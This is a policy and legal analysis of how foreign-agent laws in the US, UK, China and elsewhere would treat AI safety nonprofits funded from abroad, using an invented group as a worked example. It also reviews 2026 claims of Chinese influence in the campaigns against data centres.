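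Domino Theory also describes Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to technology executives, which has paid influencers to spread pro-AI messages and raise fears about China. Here too, viewers may not realise that the posts are paid for. FARA does not apply to undisclosed domestic corporate money, and Lyman's proposed disclosure law would cover only foreign funding.

### What OpenAI found

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity came three weeks after Lyman's first report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably from China.

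The first group's operators seem to have belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for comments in English, in which they posed as Americans. They also asked for comic strips about electricity auctions, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and argued that ordinary households were paying for the power that data centres used. Apparently fake accounts posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit an internal report on how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform noticed them.

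The second group mostly criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI also linked them to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind this group, but the operators' vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system.

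Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI could read the operators' prompts. It also had a stake in the subject, since it needs data centres and was one of the targets. But it did not exaggerate the results. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, said the debate had existed before the Chinese accounts tried to interfere in it.

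These findings are the best evidence for Lyman's concern. Somebody working for Chinese officials thought the data-centre debate was worth trying to influence by deception. There was a precedent in 2022, when a network of fake pro-China accounts campaigned against a rare-earths processing plant that the Australian company Lynas planned in Texas. China dominated that industry at the time. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, calls data centres a "ripe topic" for foreign interference. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so it would have missed an operation that used a Chinese model or human writers.

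OpenAI did not find that the operators of the fake accounts had paid or instructed any American group. FARA covers agents who operate inside the United States, so it could do little about these operators, who apparently worked from China. Platforms can close fake accounts, but requiring the Sierra Club to register would not help expose them.

Other researchers have found little more. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, followed opposition to data centres for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the discussion. The two exceptions it described to WIRED were a network of AI-generated characters that occasionally mentioned American technology companies and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Linvill also found little sign of a coordinated Chinese effort, though he could not rule out secret payments to influencers.

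### The accusations in Utah

The most specific public accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality who planned a 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. After county officials approved the project in May 2026 and protests grew, he said on Fox News that his staff had found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government, meaning Alliance for a Better Utah, a local nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied it. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that the Chinese Communist Party sent the group millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had received every year for a decade.

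O'Leary later admitted that he had "no evidence" for the accusations (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). Richards thinks such claims appeal to developers because they make opposition easier to dismiss. They did not work very well for O'Leary, who agreed in June to shrink the project by three-quarters after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

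### Three letters from Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two other Republicans wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and the heads of the president's science council. They claimed to have evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They relied on the reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, and asked for a briefing within two weeks. The technology industry group TechNet welcomed the request, while Food & Water Watch called it a disingenuous attack tied to large technology companies. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether he was worried that China was funding the movement, he said he was not.

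Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on 10 June to complain that nobody in the alleged network had been charged under FARA and to ask for a full investigation (Cotton, 2026). His only two footnotes cite Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times article on Singham. He repeated the $2 billion figure, adding that a "significant portion" had gone to groups leading the campaign against data centres, but left out the $39 million.

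OpenAI published its findings on the same day. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, responded more cautiously than Cotton. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness, but also said there were "legitimate questions" about data centres and that Americans deserved answers (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

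Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans sent the third letter on 21 July. They cited OpenAI, both Bitcoin Policy Institute reports, and news of the grand jury investigating Singham (Gooden 2026). They asked the Justice Department to examine, among other things, whether any organisations advocating on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA.

This request goes well beyond data centres. Many AI safety researchers support controls on chip exports to China, which Tricontinental opposes, but the request covers their organisations too because it names a subject without specifying a position on it. The letter's introduction is narrower, since it concerns interests aligned with China and undisclosed financial ties to America's adversaries. An official following the list of requests might examine an AI safety group with a British donor, though the introduction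 gives little reason to do so.

### Trump's posts and the September notice

Trump had changed his tone by September. On the 14th he wrote on his social network that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In another post he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world and data centres are bad for neighbourhoods were revolutionaries for an evil cause. On 19 September he wrote that the government would be looking for "BAD" and could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to do so.

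These posts treat two different groups as one. Those who warn that AI might destroy the world include AI safety researchers, some of whom work for the companies that build the data centres. Trump did not name an organisation or cite evidence that China had paid one. But he heads the government that enforces FARA, so the posts may frighten donors and staff even if no investigation follows.

The Justice Department publicly warned unregistered foreign agents two days after the first post. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, connects the two and infers that the warning was aimed at people who oppose AI. He concedes that the department did not identify any specific protests, but thinks it is "not hard to surmise" whom it meant.

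The timing and the letters from Congress that summer give his theory some support. But The People's Forum thought the same warning was aimed at opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Without an internal document or a case against an AI critic, there is no good way to choose between these readings, and the department may have meant it as a general warning with no particular movement in mind.

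As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have charged any AI safety group or data-centre opponent under FARA over its work on AI. The grand jury was still examining Singham's finances and might yet find that someone in China directed his groups' campaigns. There is no public sign that Guthrie's request for a briefing produced any findings, or that the department opened an investigation because of Cotton's or Gooden's letter. O'Leary faces a defamation lawsuit over what he said about his opponents in Utah.

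## How these laws would apply to an AI safety group funded from abroad

Several of the largest donors to AI safety groups publish their grants, so anyone can check how much of the money goes to groups in other countries. Much of it does, and the biggest source is an American foundation.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of its grants go to Britain. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists ten grants, totaling about $13 million up to February 2025, to the group that Senator Cruz accused in November 2024. The foundation also gave the University of Oxford $5.4 million for work on AI governance, according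 to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving among its main funders. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in 2025 and planned to open one in Washington in 2026. American money therefore goes to a British group, which spends some of it on advising American policymakers.

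Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is another large donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants from him, nearly all for "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. The grants include $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both American. GovAI's share was $756,000, most of it a promise to match other people's donations. Another $565,000, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was to go through an American charity, so the bank transfer would show an American payer and a British recipient but not the Estonian donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

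In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, the Canadian co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, what the institute's *Finances* calls a "large and unconditional donation." CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reported that he later said the gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current politics, and that he warned that big political campaigns about AI safety could backfire. His donation is a clear example of foreign money given without foreign direction.

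Governments also fund AI safety research. A fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the Canadian and Australian state institutes as co-funders, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Another fund, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, combines money from Jaan Tallinn and four American AI companies. A group that receives a grant from either fund may be unable to tell what percentage of the grant is foreign money.

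### An invented group

Suppose a tax-exempt American nonprofit called Northgate has its headquarters in Washington and a second office in London. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes the results and urges legislators in both countries to slow the development of the most powerful systems. Its budget is $4 million a year, of which $2.4 million (60%) comes from an American foundation, $1 million (25%) from an Estonian donor and $600,000 (15%) from a British government research grant.

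No court or ministry has ruled on such a group, so every conclusion about Northgate here is an inference from the legal texts.

If each country treats Northgate as one of its own nonprofits and looks at the whole budget, 40% of Northgate's income counts as foreign in the United States and 85% in the United Kingdom. All of it would count as foreign in a country where none of the donors is based.

### FARA

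Under FARA, which is current law, the Estonian donor and the British government are both foreign principals, but their money alone does not make Northgate an agent. The Estonian gift is the safer of the two if it is for general support, as most of Tallinn's grants are, because the donor would not be asking for anything in particular.

The British grant could involve more direction. The UK AI Security Institute offers grantees support from its own researchers, including help "in shaping projects". If British officials help design Northgate's tests, a prosecutor could call that direction. But testing a model is scientific work, so the academic exemption would probably cover the tests and the published results.

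Northgate's position would change if a British official asked its Washington staff to take the results to a Senate committee and argue for compulsory testing, because a foreign government would then be requesting political work. Northgate would have ten days to register, and a wilful failure to do so could bring five years in prison. It could not use the exemption for those who register as ordinary lobbyists instead, because that exemption excludes agents of foreign governments. It could use the exemption if the Estonian donor had made the same request. A bill that passed the Senate in late 2025 would make lobbyists declare that they are using this exemption, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026).

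Shared staff and opinions are weaker evidence of agency. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* cites a ruling that common personnel, shared facilities and similar views were not enough to make one organisation another's agent. That would help groups that second staff to governments, as GovAI did with Britain's science ministry in 2025. If a Northgate researcher spent six months in the same ministry and came back sharing its views, that would not by itself make Northgate the ministry's agent.

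The location of Northgate's headquarters may matter more than any of its grants. If its director and most of its staff moved to London, the group itself could become a foreign principal, and its Washington employees could become its agents when they lobbied. This could happen even if its donors stayed the same and the American foundation still provided most of its funding. Cruz raised the same problem in his letter about GovAI.

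### Copies of the Russian, Hungarian and Georgian laws

The Russian, Hungarian and Georgian laws do not apply to Northgate in Washington or London, and Hungary has repealed its 2017 law. But governments copy each other's laws, so it still matters how a copy would affect Northgate.

An American copy of Russia's 2012 law would cover any group that takes foreign money, in any amount, and tries to influence policy. Northgate would have to register, label its publications and file extra accounts, and its director could face up to two years in prison for deliberate evasion. It could avoid these requirements by giving up its foreign funding, which is 40% of its budget. Under a copy of Russia's 2022 law, that would not be enough, because even free advice from a Canadian statistician would count as foreign support.

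If Britain copied Hungary's 2017 law, the Estonian gift alone would be more than 30 times the threshold. Northgate would have to call itself an "organisation receiving support from abroad" on its website and in its reports, and disclose the donor's name, country and city. The fines would be trivial for a group of this size, but a court could dissolve it if it kept refusing to comply. In Britain, Northgate could not rely on the free movement of capital within the EU, the argument that defeated Hungary's law, but it could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

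A copy of Georgia's 2024 law, which applies to groups that get more than 20% of their funding from abroad, would cover Northgate in either country, and the fine for avoiding registration would be about $9,330. In Washington, Northgate could escape the law by dropping the Estonian donor, which would leave it with $600,000 of foreign money in a budget of $3 million. That is exactly 20%, so a slight rise in the pound against the dollar would bring the group back under the law. In London, unless it found new British donors, Northgate could escape the law only by cutting its foreign money from $3.4 million to $150,000, which would reduce its staff from 40 people to seven or eight.

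Georgia's rule on indirect foreign income also poses a risk to groups that rely on foundations. If Northgate's American foundation had ever accepted a gift from a Canadian, a US version of the law could treat the foundation's $2.4 million as foreign too.

Georgia's permit rule would be worse than any of these registers. If Britain adopted it, ministers would have to approve the American and Estonian grants before Northgate could use them, and using an unapproved grant could mean six years in prison. Because the same ministers would decide whether to renew the British grant, they could veto Northgate's entire budget while it was telling them that their AI policy was dangerous.

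### The FRONT Act

The Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act, or FRONT Act, is only a proposal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025, and GovInfo's *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to a committee that day.

The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (2025) would amend FARA so that a tax-exempt organisation becomes an agent if it receives "income, money, or any other thing of value" from certain people or bodies tied to a "foreign country of concern". Those countries are China, North Korea, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. The Secretary of State could add any other country, and the bill sets no criteria for doing so. The rule would cover funding from the governments, parties, citizens and organisations of those countries,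 and from organisations elsewhere that get more than half their funding from them.

None of Northgate's three donors comes from a listed country, so the group would not have to register at first. But there is no minimum amount, and Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025) notes that even a tiny gift from a listed country would seem to require registration, whether or not the organisation used the money for political work.

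If a Chinese doctoral student in Boston paid $30 for a ticket to Northgate's annual conference, Northgate would become an agent of a foreign principal, with a public file describing what it did as a result of her payment. She is a "national of a foreign country of concern", and the bill makes no exception for people who live in the United States. The same would happen if a Beijing university paid for a Northgate researcher's hotel room, or if Northgate received a large gift from a Russian who had emigrated as a child but kept his citizenship, even if he opposed the Russian government.

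Northgate could not avoid this by registering as a lobbyist, because the bill removes the lobbying exemption. The academic exemption might still help, because Northgate's campaign to slow AI development is not work for the student. But the Justice Department could argue that a group with lobbyists does not qualify.

Another proposal, the *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), is closer to ordinary disclosure. It would require certain nonprofits to report contributions from foreign governments and parties on their yearly tax returns. Northgate would probably have to report its British grant, but would not have to call itself a foreign agent.

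### Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

Britain's scheme took effect in July 2025. According to DLA Piper (2026), registration became mandatory in specified circumstances that October. The scheme's main part, the political influence tier, requires people to register if a "foreign power" directs them to carry out political influence activities in Britain, such as lobbying ministers.

The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) defines a foreign power as a head of state, a government or one of its agencies, a local authority abroad, or a governing party. Private foundations, individual donors and commercial companies do not count, even if a state owns the company. Neither do the Irish government and the EU, although the governments of other EU countries do count.

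The American foundation and the Estonian donor are private, and the British government is not a foreign power under British law, so none of Northgate's funding comes from a foreign power. Northgate has nothing to register under Britain's law, although a copy of Hungary's law would count 85% of its funding as foreign.

That could change if the Canadian government gave Northgate a grant. The next question would be whether the grant came with a direction, which the guidance defines as an instruction that a person is formally or informally obliged to follow. A request can qualify if a benefit depends on it or if refusal would have bad consequences. This definition is narrower than FARA's, under which a specific request may be enough without any pressure or reward.

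The Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) gives several examples involving charities. In one, a mental health charity asks a foreign health ministry for money to lobby British politicians about employment law, and the ministry agrees. The charity need not register, because the plan was its own. In another, a foreign ministry gives a disaster relief charity money on condition that the charity lobbies for more British aid, and the charity must register.

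If Northgate asked Canada to fund a campaign for compulsory testing of AI models in Britain, it could take the money without registering. If Canadian officials proposed the campaign and made the grant conditional on it, Northgate would have 28 days to register, and failing to do so could bring two years in prison. The distinction protects groups with their own ideas, but a foreign ministry that receives 50 applications can still fund the five it likes best, and so shape the lobbying that British ministers hear without directing any of it.

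The scheme also differs from FARA in how it treats intermediaries. If Canada paid a Toronto nonprofit to arrange lobbying in Britain, and the nonprofit hired Northgate, the nonprofit would have to register but Northgate would not. The Home Office only advises a charity in Northgate's position to check that the other organisation has registered. Under FARA, the Toronto nonprofit would be a foreign principal, so Northgate would have to register for the same work in Washington unless it qualified for an exemption.

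Formal answers to government consultations do not count as political influence. Cruz, by contrast, held GovAI's public comments to American agencies against it.

The law firm Stone King still thinks the scheme may burden innocent charities, because its scope is broad and each organisation has to judge for itself whether the scheme applies. Northgate's lawyers would have to check each grant letter from a foreign government for conditions, though this burden is small compared with losing a donor.

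A stricter "enhanced tier" covers states and state-controlled bodies that ministers name in regulations, initially including Russia and Iran. It can apply to almost any activity in Britain, political or not, and a group must register before starting work. The maximum sentence is five years. In March 2026 the government was considering adding some Chinese state-owned entities. If it named a Chinese institute that paid Northgate to run a workshop in London on preventing AI accidents, Northgate might have to register the workshop even if no politician attended.

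### China's law on overseas NGOs

The laws discussed so far apply to domestic groups with ties to someone abroad. China's law, in force since January 2017, regulates the foreign group itself. NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as its main drafter. Chinese officials see foreign NGOs first as a security issue, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*.

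The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities*, available in full from ChinaFile, applies to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits established outside the Chinese mainland. It has no funding threshold, because coverage depends on where a group was founded and whether it does anything on the mainland. Northgate would count as foreign even if all the money it spent there came from Chinese donors, and the law would bar it from soliciting donations there.

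Northgate would have two legal ways to work in China. The first would be to open a representative office, which requires at least two years of operating abroad. A government-approved organisation in Northgate's field would have to agree to supervise it, and the police would then have 60 days to decide whether to permit the office. Each year, Northgate would submit its plans to the supervisor in advance and file them with the police, and later submit an audited report on its work.

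The other way suits a group that only wants to hold a workshop. Northgate would need a Chinese partner, such as a public university or a state body, and a written agreement with it. The partner would obtain any approvals and file the details with the police 15 days before the event, and the money would go through the partner's bank account. Permission lasts up to a year.

Without an office or a filing, Northgate may not work in mainland China or pay anyone else to work there on its behalf. If it sent a researcher in Shanghai $5,000 to survey Chinese companies' safety practices, both sides could be breaking the law. The police could confiscate the money, ban Northgate from China for five years and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. The researcher would face the same detention if he knew that Northgate had not filed, and he is at greater risk than a director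 in Washington because he is in China.

The law also forbids foreign groups to carry out or finance "political activities", but does not define them. A workshop on how to test a model for dangerous abilities would probably be allowed, but one on whether China should stop training larger models might not be, since it concerns a major national industry. If a group engages in political activity, or spreads "harmful information" that damages national interests, those responsible can be detained for up to 15 days without a criminal conviction, and the group can be put on a list of unwelcome organisations. The police may also inspect premises, copy documents and ask a court to freeze bank accounts.

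Under Article 53, exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, scientific and engineering research institutes, or academic organisations follow other state rules instead, although the ban on political activity still applies. A university laboratory that studies AI safety clearly qualifies. Northgate's technical team might call itself a research institute, but that claim would be harder to accept because Northgate also has lobbyists. It would be safer for Northgate to let a university organise the event and to send a researcher as a guest.

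A single joint workshop would be risky for Northgate in both China and the United States. The Chinese law would require Northgate to work through a Chinese partner, and if that partner paid for dinner, the FRONT Act, a US bill, could require Northgate to register as a foreign agent.

| Law or design | Status | What is foreign about Northgate | Must it act? | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
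| FARA | US law | Estonian donor and British government | Only if one of them requests or directs covered work | 5 years in prison |
| Russian design, in Washington | Imagined copy | 40% of income, or any foreign influence | Register and label | 2 years in prison |
| Hungarian design, in London | Imagined copy of a repealed law | 85% of income | Register, label and name donors | Dissolution |
| Georgian threshold, in Washington | Imagined copy | 40% of income | Register | Fine of about $9,330 |
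| Georgian permit rule, in London | Imagined copy | 85% of income | Get approval for each foreign grant | 6 years in prison |
| FRONT Act | US proposal | Nothing, until a gift from a listed country | Not yet | 5 years in prison, as under FARA |
| Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | UK law | Nothing, until a foreign government directs it | No | 2 years, or 5 in the enhanced tier |
| Overseas-NGO law | Chinese law | The group itself | Only if it works in mainland China | 15 days' detention and exclusion from China |

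### What makes such groups exposed

Depending on three donors endangers Northgate under every law in the table. A subpoena or an angry letter to the American foundation could cost Northgate 60% of its income, even if no one accused Northgate of anything. The British grant is not secure either. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds AI safety groups, says political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened. More donors may appear, since Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. A group that took this money would depend less on foreign donors but more on people who made their fortunes in the industry it wants to restrain.

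Some donors also publish policy goals. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. If Northgate's Estonian donor published a similar list and Northgate campaigned for off-switches, a critic could say the donor had requested the campaign. Under the American appeals court's 1982 test, a list addressed to every possible applicant is probably too general to be a "request". An email telling Northgate which senator to visit would more likely count as one.

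Joint work with foreign state institutes creates the most plausible FARA problem, because officials and researchers who talk every week will sometimes ask each other for favours. The work often requires this contact because governments run some of the main testing programmes. Northgate would be safer if its British colleagues sent their own staff to brief American officials.

Contact with Chinese researchers is legally harmless under FARA unless someone in China asks for political work, but the political risk is much greater. GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a roundtable in September 2025 on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China on AI. A hostile legislator could describe such a meeting as an attempt to weaken American policy on China's behalf, although the hosts were British and such talks need someone who will speak to both sides.

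Northgate's call to slow AI development could also lead officials to investigate it, even though neither FARA nor the British scheme makes an opinion evidence of agency. A group that asks the government to restrain a strategic industry will have rich opponents and will be easy to accuse of helping a rival country.

### What protects them

In Washington and London, Northgate's best protection is that the existing laws apply only if a foreigner does more than pay. Northgate can easily strengthen that protection by keeping dated records. If its board decides in January to brief senators on testing, and a British official suggests the same briefing in March, the January minutes are evidence that Northgate was acting for itself. They would not prove it, because a group can agree to do for someone else what it already planned to do.

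Northgate would have a weaker proportionality argument in European courts than a clinic or an animal shelter, because it exists to influence policy. It would probably have to accept a law that made every large campaigning group publish its main donors. It could object much more convincingly to a foreign-agent label, or to a rule that made it name its Estonian donor but not a British donor who gave the same amount.

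American courts also limit the state's power to demand donors' names. California once required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The state promised to keep them confidential, but nearly 2,000 of the filings appeared on its public website. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. The majority held that a demand for donors' names must be narrowly tailored to an important public interest, even if the state keeps the names confidential. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation.

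The ruling went further than the NAACP's 1958 victory because it protected every charity in California, including those whose donors did not mind publicity. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that a group should have to show that disclosure would actually burden its supporters.

*Bonta* would give Northgate a good argument against the FRONT Act. The government has a stronger interest in exposing Chinese or Russian influence than California had in administrative convenience, but a rule that applies to a $30 conference ticket is not narrowly tailored. Northgate would have to bring the case itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning would probably apply to an Estonian living in Estonia. A rule limited to large gifts from foreign governments would be much harder to defeat.

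The ruling protects small donors more than donors like Tallinn, who publish their grants anyway. It also offers little help against a targeted investigation. The majority suggested that California could have subpoenaed the charities it suspected, and Congress and a grand jury have used subpoenas against the groups funded by Singham.
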